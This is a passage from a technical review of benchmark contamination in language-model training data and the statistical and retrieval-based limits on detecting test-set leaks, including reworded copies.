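The held-out questions never enter the training data, but they cannot replace the second model as the clean comparison when training also raises accuracy on them, as in the MuSR experiment described earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MBPP and half of ZebraLogic, and repeated all three experiments with exact copies. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

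| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Rewordings: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | +21.9 / +21.3 | +19.8 / +20.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4% | +16.6 / +2.4 | +8.7 / +7.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | +11.5 / +6.5 | +2.3 / −0.7 |

The MuSR row uses new stories from unchanged trees, and the ZebraLogic row uses only paraphrases. Combining paraphrasing with reordered clues and substituted categories lowered ZebraLogic accuracy. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test.

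On MuSR, the gap between the halves is as small with exact copies as with rewordings. On MBPP, the gap is 14.2 points with exact copies but 1.5 points with rewordings, which is well within random error.

These experiments had no paired clean model, so the gains include anything the models learned from the format of the training data. That data contained step-by-step solutions written by stronger models, and the choice of teacher model changed MuSR scores by about 4 to 5 points. Fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely changed MuSR scores, so a similar topic alone does not explain the gain. But those texts were not MuSR-style murder mysteries. A comparison model trained on newly generated mysteries, with solutions from the same teacher, would show how much of the gain comes from practice on that type of question.

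The experiment at a realistic rate of exposure did include paired clean models. The next table shows the percentage-point gains over those clean models after ten passes. The last column shows the result of applying the contrast formula to the published accuracies.

| Model | Leaked text | Gain, seen half | Gain, unseen half | Paired contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Rewordings | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
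| Olmo 3 7B | Exact copies | 23.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Rewordings | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Exact copies | 38.8 | 6.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Rewordings | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Exact copies | 37.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 |

For Olmo 3, the contrast is four times as large for exact copies as for rewordings. Yet rewordings raised the score on the whole benchmark by about as much, 14.2 points against 11.6. Rearranging the formula shows why:

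$$D=(E_1-E_0)-(H_1-H_0)$$

The contrast is the gain on exposed questions minus the spillover, so it excludes any gain the two halves share. It is the right measure for a detector that has to tell leaked questions from unleaked ones, because a shared gain doesn't help distinguish them. To measure score inflation, researchers need the two gains separately.

The gains also depend on when the researchers stop training. After five passes, Olmo 3 had gained almost nothing from the rewordings. Part of its later gain on the unseen half came from the clean model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

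### Matching the amount of exposure

A comparison between exact copies and rewordings is fair only if the model is trained on equal amounts of each. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which scores rose predictably with model size and the number of repetitions. Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole training set. Models can also forget a text that appears only early in training. Researchers therefore have to match the number of copies, their total length, their position in training and the amount of other training text.

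One way to keep the total constant is to replace ordinary text instead of adding to it. Spiesberger and colleagues gave the clean model 10,000 training examples and swapped 500 of them for duplicates in each contaminated version. Wei and colleagues inserted test questions between documents and trimmed each training sequence back to its original length. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

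Models trained on equal numbers of copies may still not have equal exposure. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained one model on four wordings of each sum and another on a single wording repeated four times. The first averaged 61.4% and the second 71.0% on three wordings that neither had seen. They suggest that training can focus on the task when the wording stays the same.

This makes the results in the last table harder to interpret. The exact-copy models were trained on the same text four times for each question, while the others were trained on four different rewordings. Some of the difference between them may come from repetition rather than wording. Training another model on one rewording repeated four times would separate the two effects.

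### Machine-made and natural rewordings

To see how often natural duplicates are paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues took 2,350 of the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data and had a language model sort them by form. The table shows the shares for the two programming benchmarks.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
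| Different human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Paraphrases like those that Shihab and colleagues planted make up at most a fifth of these duplicates. In one MBPP question, the task is to find the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a binary string. In its duplicate in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any consecutive run in a list of numbers. Solving the second problem is enough to solve the first, but a pipeline that requires each text to imply the other would reject the pair.

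An oracle test built on paraphrases therefore sets an upper bound on how well paraphrases can be detected. The bound is likely to be lower for duplicates that share only an algorithm with the test question, because they have less wording in common with it.

Researchers could plant natural duplicates instead, but this conflicts with the need for a benchmark the model hasn't seen. MBPP has many natural duplicates, so Olmo 3 had already trained on some for every question. Spiesberger and colleagues found none for MuSR in the data they searched, which made it a cleaner starting point, but they had to generate all of its duplicates and use the rate of exposure from MBPP.

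## The ceiling when the training data can be searched

An auditor with access to a model's training data still has to find which of perhaps hundreds of millions of texts reword a test question. String matching misses most rewordings, and using a language model to compare every text with every question would take too much compute. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage search that needs less compute, the LLM Decontaminator, and several later audits use the same approach.

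### Retrieve, then judge

The search has four steps:

1. Convert every test question and every training text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each question, rank the training texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Keep the k most similar texts.
3. Have a language model judge whether each of these texts is a duplicate of the question.
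4. Count the question as contaminated if the judge accepts at least one of them.

Retrieval makes the judging practical. Spiesberger and colleagues compared each test question with about 350 million training texts. Without retrieval, a judge would need to read about 164 billion pairs for their 468 CodeForces problems. Keeping only the 100 closest matches from each of five training datasets reduces this to 234,000 pairs.

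Yang and colleagues tested the method on three MMLU subjects, using 100 reworded pairs (a question and its rewording) and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are reworded pairs) and recall (the share of reworded pairs that the method flags). Guessing scores 0.5 on this test.

| Method | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | US history, English | Chinese translations, all three |
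|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-QA embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 to 1 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

Word overlap scored zero partly because the team had used only rewordings that passed an overlap check. Embeddings alone were unreliable. The multilingual model's score of 0.111 on US history means it found at most 12 of the 100 rewordings. No single similarity threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss rewordings in sociology, and 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The LLM Decontaminator flagged no random pairs, so its scores mean it found about 89 to 98 of every 100 rewordings.

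This was mainly a test of the judge, because the researchers had already matched each question with its rewording. In a real audit, the search first has to find the rewording among millions of other texts.

*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) reports a newer comparison on samples from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The table shows F1 scores for three kinds of contamination. "Related material" means generated problems of a similar type that do not paraphrase any test question.

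| Method | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Related material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-word overlap | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.165 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.520 | 0.695 | 0.490 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.550 |
| Mehta's combined detector | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.755 |

The LLM Decontaminator again did better on paraphrases than word overlap or embeddings alone, but by a smaller margin than in 2023. It scored lower on exact copies than on paraphrases, which is odd because identical texts should be the easiest to judge. This was also a small study by a single author. The low scores on related material are hard to interpret too, because a judge deciding whether two texts pose the same question should reject many of those pairs.

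### Why retrieval limits recall

A judge can't accept a text it never sees. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes. The search then finds a contaminated question only if at least one of its duplicates is among the k texts retrieved, so its recall is

$$\text{recall}(k)=\frac{\text{questions with a duplicate among their } k \text{ closest texts}}{\text{questions with a duplicate anywhere in the data}}$$

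This is the ceiling for any search that uses the same embeddings and the same k, however good the judge is. A careless judge can appear to exceed it by accepting an unrelated text for a question whose real duplicate ranked below the top k, but those detections are correct only by chance.

Spiesberger and colleagues published the figures needed to estimate this ceiling for CodeForces. They found a duplicate among the top 100 matches for 75.9% of problems, but the single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4%. A search with k = 1 therefore finds duplicates for about 37% as many problems as a search with k = 100.

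Nobody knows how many of the problems have a duplicate in the searched data. If the judge's labels are correct, the share is between 75.9% and 100%, so recall also lies within a range.

| Texts retrieved per question | Problems found | Recall if 75.9% have a duplicate | Recall if all have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 37% | 28% |
| 100 | 75.9% | 100% | 76% |

The loss from a small k depends on the benchmark. For about 90% of MBPP questions, the closest match was already a duplicate, probably because short Python exercises have so many duplicates that one usually ranks first.

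Yang and colleagues searched CodeAlpaca and part of the FLAN training collection with k = 1. They found rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval questions (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 machine-written programming examples, and rewordings of 0.5% of MMLU questions in the part of FLAN they searched. Both figures could be well below the true shares.

An oracle test can measure the retrieval ceiling without training a model. Researchers would add one rewording of each test question to the corpus, run the search, and count how often that rewording appears in the top k results. The result would be exact for those rewordings and that corpus. It would probably overstate how often the search finds natural duplicates that share only an algorithm with the test question.

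### How far to trust the prevalence figures

The 100% figure for MBPP comes from checking each question's top 100 matches in each training dataset. When Spiesberger and colleagues instead judged 100 texts drawn at random from the most similar 0.1%, they still found a duplicate for 99.6% of the questions. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

The researchers had the resources to embed only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If a question has ten duplicates scattered through the full pretraining data, a 1% random sample has only about a 10% chance of containing any of them. The shares for the whole corpus could therefore be higher, except for MBPP's, which is already 100%.

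Errors by the judge could push the figures in either direction. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the judge's:

- The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that they considered exact or equivalent.
- When the training text posed a broader problem that includes the test question, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs.
- It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any non-duplicate category.

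Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds. The error rates alone don't establish this, because the judge checks 100 or more retrieved texts for each CodeForces problem, and it could wrongly accept any of the non-duplicates, which are the majority. If it wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, and these errors were independent, it would flag 63% of clean questions at k = 100. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 10%.

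The team reduced this problem by having a stronger model recheck every pair the first judge accepted. But the published error rates are for the first judge, and even a final error rate well below 1% would matter for CodeForces. Such errors would also make the 37% recall estimate at k = 1 too low, because some of the extra problems found at k = 100 would be false positives.

False positives can't explain the MBPP result. About 40% of MBPP's sampled matches were duplicates, but in the human check the first judge wrongly accepted only 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs.

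### Cut-offs in developers' own searches

Developers who use this kind of search often filter the results further before they reach the judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a search of their fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. For each test question, the search selects the 20 training examples with the highest combined score for wording and meaning, plus the top two on each measure alone. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges a pair only if its embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or the training example contains at least half of the question's short word sequences.

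A duplicate that falls below both thresholds never reaches the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the share of true duplicates rose most steeply between similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, and they suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6. They used a different embedding model, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a threshold of 0.75 could exclude many true duplicates.

An upper limit on similarity can also exclude duplicates. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search that kept only candidates with similarities between 0.75 and 0.95, on the grounds that exact matching would already have caught anything closer. But a light rewording can have a similarity above 0.95 without being an exact match. The report also describes checking for shared sequences of eight words or tokens, which would catch some of these rewordings but miss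 any that changed every such sequence.

### What string search measures

String search takes little enough computation to cover far more text. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of internet text. The compressed index is 44% of the size of the original text, and it can be used to count the occurrences of any exact string within seconds. They used it to check 24 benchmarks. For each test question, they took a 50-character string starting at each successive word and looked up every string in the index. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared, "suspicious" if 20% to 80% did, and "clean" otherwise.

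Changing a few words is enough to defeat this test. A 300-character question made of 50 five-letter words yields 42 strings. Changing one word in the middle breaks nine of them, which leaves 79% intact and moves the question from dirty to suspicious. Four well-spaced changes leave 14% intact, and the question counts as clean.

Across the four collections for which Xu and colleagues list results, at most 1.4% of MBPP questions were dirty. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP question, though in different training data. For a more direct comparison, they ran a 50-character match, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, on the duplicate pairs they had already confirmed. It caught 0.27% of the MBPP pairs and 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the standard filters together caught 0.57% and 10.9%, respectively.

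String search can also overstate contamination. SQuAD had the highest dirty rate, 40.1%, but for reading-comprehension benchmarks Xu and colleagues searched for the passage rather than the question, so a model may have seen the passage without the question. In the other benchmarks, some matches were accidental. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is both a question in a common-sense benchmark and a line in an unrelated dialogue. Such false positives made up 1% to 3% of dirty entries, depending on the collection, and in another 11% to 30% the question appeared without its answer.

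String search shows how widely a benchmark's exact text has spread, but a low match rate is weak evidence that the training data contains no rewordings. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a scan of all the training data for eight-token sequences from 208 benchmarks, which found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The paper notes that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

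### The GPQA Diamond leak

In 2026, outsiders found a reworded test set in the published training data of Soofi S, an open German-English model. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* and explained how the leak happened. The leak included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Liquid AI, *GPQA Diamond*).

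The developers had deliberately trained on paraphrases of the official training sets of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Benchmarks usually label their training and test questions separately, but GPQA has no training set, and its test questions carry the default label "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so it included these test questions.

QA-base, the collection of paraphrases, made up about 0.05% of the data for the late training phase that contained it. During that phase, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 questions. The developers were tracking the score but saw nothing unusual, because it rose gradually and other benchmarks improved by similar amounts (HumanEval gained 18.3 points). Without a matched clean model, nobody can tell how much of the GPQA gain came from the leak.

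Outsiders could find the leak because the developers had published the dataset. If they had released only the model's weights, an outside auditor would have had to rely on the model's behaviour, and the score showed no sign of the leak. Even though the developers had the data throughout, they missed the leak until other people read the dataset.

Once they knew about the problem, records of how they had built the dataset helped more than a search for similar text would have. They checked the source files of every benchmark in the collection and found that the same mistake had let in test questions from TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which they had reported scores on. They withdrew the GPQA results, recalculated every model's averages without them, and released a corrected dataset.

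The developers have since started checking each benchmark against a list of approved training sets, which addresses the cause. They also now screen the final training data for word sequences shared with their test sets. This screening can catch verbatim copies, but it could easily miss paraphrases like the ones that leaked.

### What full access does not settle

Even with all the training data and unlimited time, an auditor has to decide when two texts are the same question. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. In a test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half one person's age and twice another's. Both problems ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. The method is the same, but the answer is 50 for the test problem and 47 for the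 training problem.

This is not a duplicate under a definition that requires the same meaning and answer, but it probably is under the definition Spiesberger and colleagues use, because someone who has learned to solve one can solve the other. Yang and colleagues leave the question open.

The choice has a large effect on measured prevalence. In the earlier breakdown by form, near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations together make up only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The two prevalence figures also don't measure quite the same thing, because Spiesberger and colleagues gave the judges different instructions for each benchmark. For MBPP, the training task had to be the same as the test task or include it. For CodeForces, a text could also count if it supplied an insight needed for a major part of the solution.

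A match also doesn't show where a text came from. One MBPP question asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the search found a one-line function that does this in another programming language. Its author could easily have written it without having seen MBPP. Dates sometimes help, since a text older than the benchmark can't be a copy of it. But the benchmark question may have been taken from the text, as with AIME problems and other material that was already public.

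If the author wrote the text independently, the rule from Angulo and colleagues would not count it as direct exposure. That rule is suitable for auditing whether a developer let test questions leak, but it is less useful for interpreting a score, because a model can learn the solution from either leaked questions or independently written text.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may want their training data to cover every common task, in which case finding the sphere function there is not a fault, and a model that has learned it can still be useful. They accept this aim as valid, but argue that developers should then say explicitly that their scores don't come from a strict separation of training and test data. An auditor can show the difference by counting copies and rewordings separately from texts that share only a method, with a third count for texts of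 unknown origin.

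## The ceiling when only the model can be questioned

How much an auditor can learn from a model's behaviour alone depends on how differently the model responds to seen and unseen questions, how many of the benchmark's questions leaked, and how many questions the auditor can ask. Shihab and colleagues use these quantities to derive a limit on the statistical power of benchmark-level detectors.

### Seen and clean questions as a mixture

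For each question, the auditor records an outcome $Y$. This could be whether the model answered correctly, the average log probability of the question's words, or several measurements together. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of $Y$ on clean questions and $P_1$ its distribution on questions the model saw in training. An auditor who picks questions at random from a benchmark with exposed fraction $\alpha$ draws outcomes from a mixture of the two:

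$$Q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha P_1$$

The test has to decide whether the outcomes of $m$ questions came from $P_0$ alone or from this mixture.

The model assumes that the auditor has clean questions that match the suspect ones, and that $P_0$ and $P_1$ do not depend on $\alpha$. The second assumption fails when training on leaked questions also changes the language model's behaviour on clean ones, as in the MuSR experiments. The $m$ questions must also be independent, so repeated answers to the same question, or to rewordings of it, count as one outcome.

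### Separability

The likelihood ratio $r(Y)=P_1(Y)/P_0(Y)$ is the number of times more likely an outcome is on a seen question than on a clean one. Separability, $\rho$, measures how far this ratio typically is from 1 on clean questions:

$$\rho^2=\mathbb{E}_0\big[(r(Y)-1)^2\big]$$

In the earlier example, a model gets 50% of clean questions and 90% of leaked ones right. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a right answer and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a wrong one. Both values are 0.8 away from 1, so $\rho$ is 0.8.

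If training on a question doesn't change the distribution of the recorded outcome, then $P_1=P_0$, the ratio is always 1 and $\rho$ is 0. The mixture then equals $P_0$ for every $\alpha$, so a test's power equals its false positive rate however many questions the auditor asks. At the other extreme, if seen questions sometimes produce an outcome that clean ones never do, $\rho$ is infinite and one such outcome proves contamination.

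### The power limit

For any test with a false positive rate of at most $\tau$, Shihab and colleagues prove that

$$\text{power}\le\tau+\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m-1}$$

When the signal is weak, the second term is close to $\tfrac12\,\alpha\rho\sqrt m$, so detection depends on the product $\alpha\rho\sqrt m$. A leak shifts the average of the best possible score in proportion to $\alpha\rho$, while the random error in that average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. If the exposed fraction halves, the auditor needs four times as many questions to have the same chance of detecting the leak.

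If 5% of a 198-question benchmark leaked and $\rho$ is 0.7, then $\alpha\rho\sqrt m$ is about 0.49, and no test with a 5% false positive rate can have more than 31% power. The paper also derives a large-sample approximation, which gives the best test only about 12% power.

The proven limit on the best test's power is loose for stronger signals. At a 5% false positive rate, it reaches 100%, and so is uninformative, once $\alpha\rho\sqrt m$ is about 1.24. The approximation gives a power of only about 34% at that point, so it is the more useful guide to the ceiling, though it isn't guaranteed to hold for a small benchmark.

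The limit remains even if an auditor tests the whole benchmark instead of a random sample. Similar limits apply when a fixed but unknown set of questions leaked, and when the auditor chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers.

### The likelihood-ratio oracle

The test that comes closest to the limit averages $r(Y)-1$ over the questions. Running it requires exact knowledge of $P_0$ and $P_1$, so only an oracle can do it. For 80% power at a 5% false positive rate, this oracle needs approximately

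$$m_{\text{oracle}}\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\rho}\right)^2$$

questions. The constant is the sum of two values from the normal distribution, 1.645 for the false positive rate and about 0.84 for the power.

A real auditor has a score such as Min-K% in place of the true ratio. If $f$ is the score and $\sigma_0$ its standard deviation on clean questions, its efficacy is

$$e=\frac{|\mathbb{E}_1 f-\mathbb{E}_0 f|}{\sigma_0}$$

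The same calculation applies to the average score, with $e$ in place of $\rho$. Efficacy cannot exceed separability. The gap between the two means can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_1 f-\mathbb{E}_0 f=\mathbb{E}_0\big[(r-1)(f-\mathbb{E}_0 f)\big]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\rho\sigma_0$ in absolute value, and dividing by $\sigma_0$ gives $e\le\rho$. The two are equal only if the score is a straight-line function of the likelihood ratio.

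If the auditor records only whether each answer is right or wrong, accuracy meets this condition. Its efficacy in the example is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same as $\rho$. Suppose the auditor also knows which questions are hard. As before, the model gets 10% of hard clean questions and 90% of easy clean ones right, and 90% of both kinds once they have leaked. A right answer to a hard question is then nine times as likely if the question leaked, and $\rho$ rises to 1.89. Plain accuracy does not account for difficulty, so its efficacy is still 0.8. If 20% of the benchmark leaked, a test of accuracy needs about 240 questions and the oracle needs about 43, a difference due entirely to how each test uses the same answers.

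### The trace left by each kind of exposure

Shihab and colleagues measured how strongly different kinds of exposure affect a text's score, which is the average log probability of its words. They continued training Pythia-160M, an open 160-million-parameter model, for 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with SQuAD material. In the main condition, the training data included four copies of each of 200 questions and left out another 200. The table shows the paired contrast in units of the clean model's spread, with the standard deviation across the five pairs of contaminated and clean models.

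| Leaked text | Paired contrast | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 ± 0.07 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Answers only | −0.01 ± 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

The order was the same in all five pairs, but the doses were unequal because only 138 questions had an acceptable paraphrase. The differences between neighbouring rows were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.094 for each). In two of the five paraphrase runs, the permutation test built on these scores gave too many false positives when the audit set contained no exposed questions.

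Efficacy is only a lower bound on separability, so the near-zero contrast for answers doesn't prove that $P_1=P_0$. Another measurement, such as the model's accuracy, might still reveal the leak.

Other work suggests that rewording can weaken the trace more than it did here. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports that membership inference attacks worked on models trained on a dataset's unmodified text but performed much worse on models fine-tuned on paraphrases of it.

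### How many questions an audit needs

With efficacy in place of separability, the number of questions needed for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate is

$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

The next table uses the contrasts above as efficacies, for illustration only. The last two columns are for a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond.

| Leaked text | Questions needed if 20% leaked | Exposed fraction detected 80% of the time | Exposed fraction detected 50% of the time |
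|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 150 | 17% | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 315 | 25% | 17% |
| Shuffled words | 800 | 40% | 27% |

If a quarter of the 198 questions had leaked as paraphrases, the test would miss the leak one time in five. If fewer than about 17% had leaked, it would miss the leak more than half the time.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the average clean score exactly. In practice, the auditor has to estimate it from $n_0$ clean questions, which reduces the effective number of questions to

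$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{1/m+1/n_0}$$

With 250 clean questions, a 198-question benchmark has an effective size of only 110, which raises the smallest paraphrase leak that the test detects 80% of the time from 25% to 34% of the benchmark. Adding more suspect questions helps, but the effective size can never exceed 250. Detecting a 20% paraphrase leak takes an effective size of 315, so the auditor would need more clean questions too.

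Small benchmarks have caused this problem in real audits. Zarzecki and colleagues found that one of the methods they tested, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, had too little statistical power on benchmark-sized datasets.

Estimating how much of the benchmark leaked takes far more data than detecting a leak. Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower confidence bound on $\alpha$ that assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. With 512 audited texts, the bound was zero in every case. They calculate that certifying an exposed fraction of 10% to 20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 texts in each comparison group.

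### When the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues tested the sample-size formula in 12 experiments with small models. In each one, they split a collection of news or Wikipedia articles at random and trained a model on one half. They then assembled audit sets in which 20% of the articles came from the training half. Nine experiments passed their validity checks, one of which required that a classifier given only the text be unable to tell the two halves apart.

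The formula set the budget too low in all nine experiments. It prescribed between 14 and 72 articles to reach 80% power, but the measured power ranged from 1% to 74%. In the eight experiments where the researchers could estimate the number of articles needed, the formula prescribed 54% to 86% of that number.

The researchers suspect that the formula failed because of the normal approximation, which is least accurate for small samples, and the permutation test, which produced fewer false positives than its 5% allowance. They did not test the two explanations separately. Poor efficacy estimates don't seem to be the main cause, because in an earlier round of valid experiments where the formula also failed, efficacy differed by a factor of at most 1.35 between the planning and audit data.

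Simulating the actual test gave better budgets. The researchers drew scores at random from the planning data, ran the permutation test on them many times, and looked for the smallest sample that reliably gave 80% power. They then checked that size on held-out planning data and increased it by up to a factor of two if it fell short.

The resulting budgets were between one and two times the size needed and gave 78.5% to 92% power in eight of the nine experiments. In the ninth, the simulation found no adequate size, so it gave no budget. The formula had given 22 articles for that experiment, and the test had 1% power.

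The formula may work better for the larger samples in the table above. For three of the models trained on exact SQuAD copies, it gave required sample sizes of 208, 301 and 371 questions. The researchers tested only sizes that doubled at each step, and each of these figures fell between the last size with too little power and the first with enough. These results are consistent with the formula being about right, but the tested sizes were too far apart to confirm it.

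### Weaker traces after ordinary pretraining

The SQuAD experiment put four copies of each question into a short training run. Four copies spread through a full pretraining run may leave much less of a trace. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, studied this using OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families with published pretraining data. An index of that data gives the exact number of times each sentence appears.

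The test sentences came from the middle of six well-known novels. Most of the unseen sentences were copies with one word changed that did not appear in the index of the training data. A loss-based score on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model separated seen from unseen sentences with an AUC of 0.60. Sentences that appeared more often were not easier to detect. The AUC was 0.66 for those that appeared 1 to 9 times and 0.57 for those that appeared 100 to 999 times, a difference within random error.

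Even the AUC of 0.60 probably reflects something other than memory, because the model preferred the author's original word to its replacement by about the same margin whether the sentence had appeared once or a hundred times. For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC rose to 0.83. But famous lines are common in both training collections, so the effect of exposure is hard to separate from the effect of fame.

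Nik Khah also compared how well two models of similar size, one from each family, predicted the same sentence. This largely cancels out the sentence's difficulty, leaving the difference in how often it appeared in each model's training data. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the model with more exposure had a slightly lower loss. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

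The result concerns sentences from novels rather than benchmark questions, and the index counts only exact copies. Still, it suggests that $P_1$ can be very close to $P_0$ after ordinary pretraining. If a score's efficacy were only 0.1, an auditor would need about 620 questions for 80% power, even if every question had leaked. With a 198-question benchmark, the test would miss the leak more than half the time.

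### Reading the model's internal activations

Each of these limits applies to one kind of access. An auditor who has the model's weights can also read its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Like any extra information, activations may raise the ceiling, but a detector benefits only if it uses them well.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for mathematics questions with numerical answers. At each layer, it measures how strongly the model favours each digit as the start of its answer. The idea is that a model settles on a memorized answer in earlier layers than on one it has to work out. A small neural network then classifies the pattern across layers.

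The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, alongside the test of whether the model can complete a question exactly. The detectors received either the original questions or versions that GPT-4o-mini reworded or translated into French.

| Question given to the model | LogitTrace: true / false positive rate | Completion test: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% / 5.6% | 100% / 11.6% |
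| Reworded | 63.1% / 2.2% | 16.7% / 3.7% |
| French translation | 20.0% / 1.5% | 12.2% / 2.6% |

On reworded questions, LogitTrace's AUC fell only from 0.982 to 0.944. It still ranked most contaminated questions above clean ones, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many of the missed questions.

We can learn little about rephrased contamination from these results, because He and colleagues reworded the questions they gave the model, not the text in its training data. They also labelled a question as contaminated only if the model could complete it exactly, which is why the completion test scores 100% on the originals. The clean questions came from different benchmarks, so the detector may partly be recognising the benchmark. This problem can be serious. In *Excess Separability*, a classifier that never used the audited model separated WikiMIA's seen and unseen texts, which come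 from different periods, with about 86% accuracy.

A fine-tuning experiment by He and colleagues keeps differences between benchmarks from affecting the result by testing the same questions before and after exposure. LogitTrace flagged 2.2% of the questions before training and between 14.9% and 45.1% after 32 passes over them, depending on how many parameters the researchers trained. The model with the 45.1% rate could complete 78.5% of the questions exactly. The detector therefore responds to exposure, but even at its highest rate it missed more than half of the questions, which the model had just seen 32 times in their original wording.

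*Excess Separability* trains a linear classifier at every layer to separate suspect questions from reference questions. The classifier uses only activations from before the answer, taken from the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer adds to. The method then subtracts a baseline for differences in the text itself and tests how the remaining separation changes from layer to layer.

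The paper applies this method to a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Its developers had inserted randomly selected test questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data, 7 times each for one version and 50 times each for another. None of the four comparisons gave a reliable detection. One had a p-value of 0.0075, but it came from the version with 7 copies rather than 50, and the p-value rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in the baseline.

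The paper reports no measured results for this method on reworded questions, only made-up values to illustrate how such results would look. The method's failure on exact copies doesn't set a ceiling for activation-based detectors either, because a linear classifier can miss information that the activations contain in a more complex form.

### When a relative of the text was in the training data

A positive result can also be misleading. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied texts that were not in the training data but had near-duplicates there. Detectors usually set their threshold using clean texts that have no near-duplicates in the training data.

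The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles, including some that different outlets had published in slightly different versions. With a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate, LiRA flagged 99.7% of articles that were absent from the training data but had a near-duplicate in it. In a second experiment with Wikipedia text and a smaller model, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

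Removing near-duplicates from the training data did not prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues ran a standard filter that removes pairs of texts sharing at least 80% of their five-token sequences, then retrained the model. A loss-based test with a threshold meant to give 5% false positives still flagged 92% to 99% of the articles that were absent from the training data but had related texts that remained after filtering.

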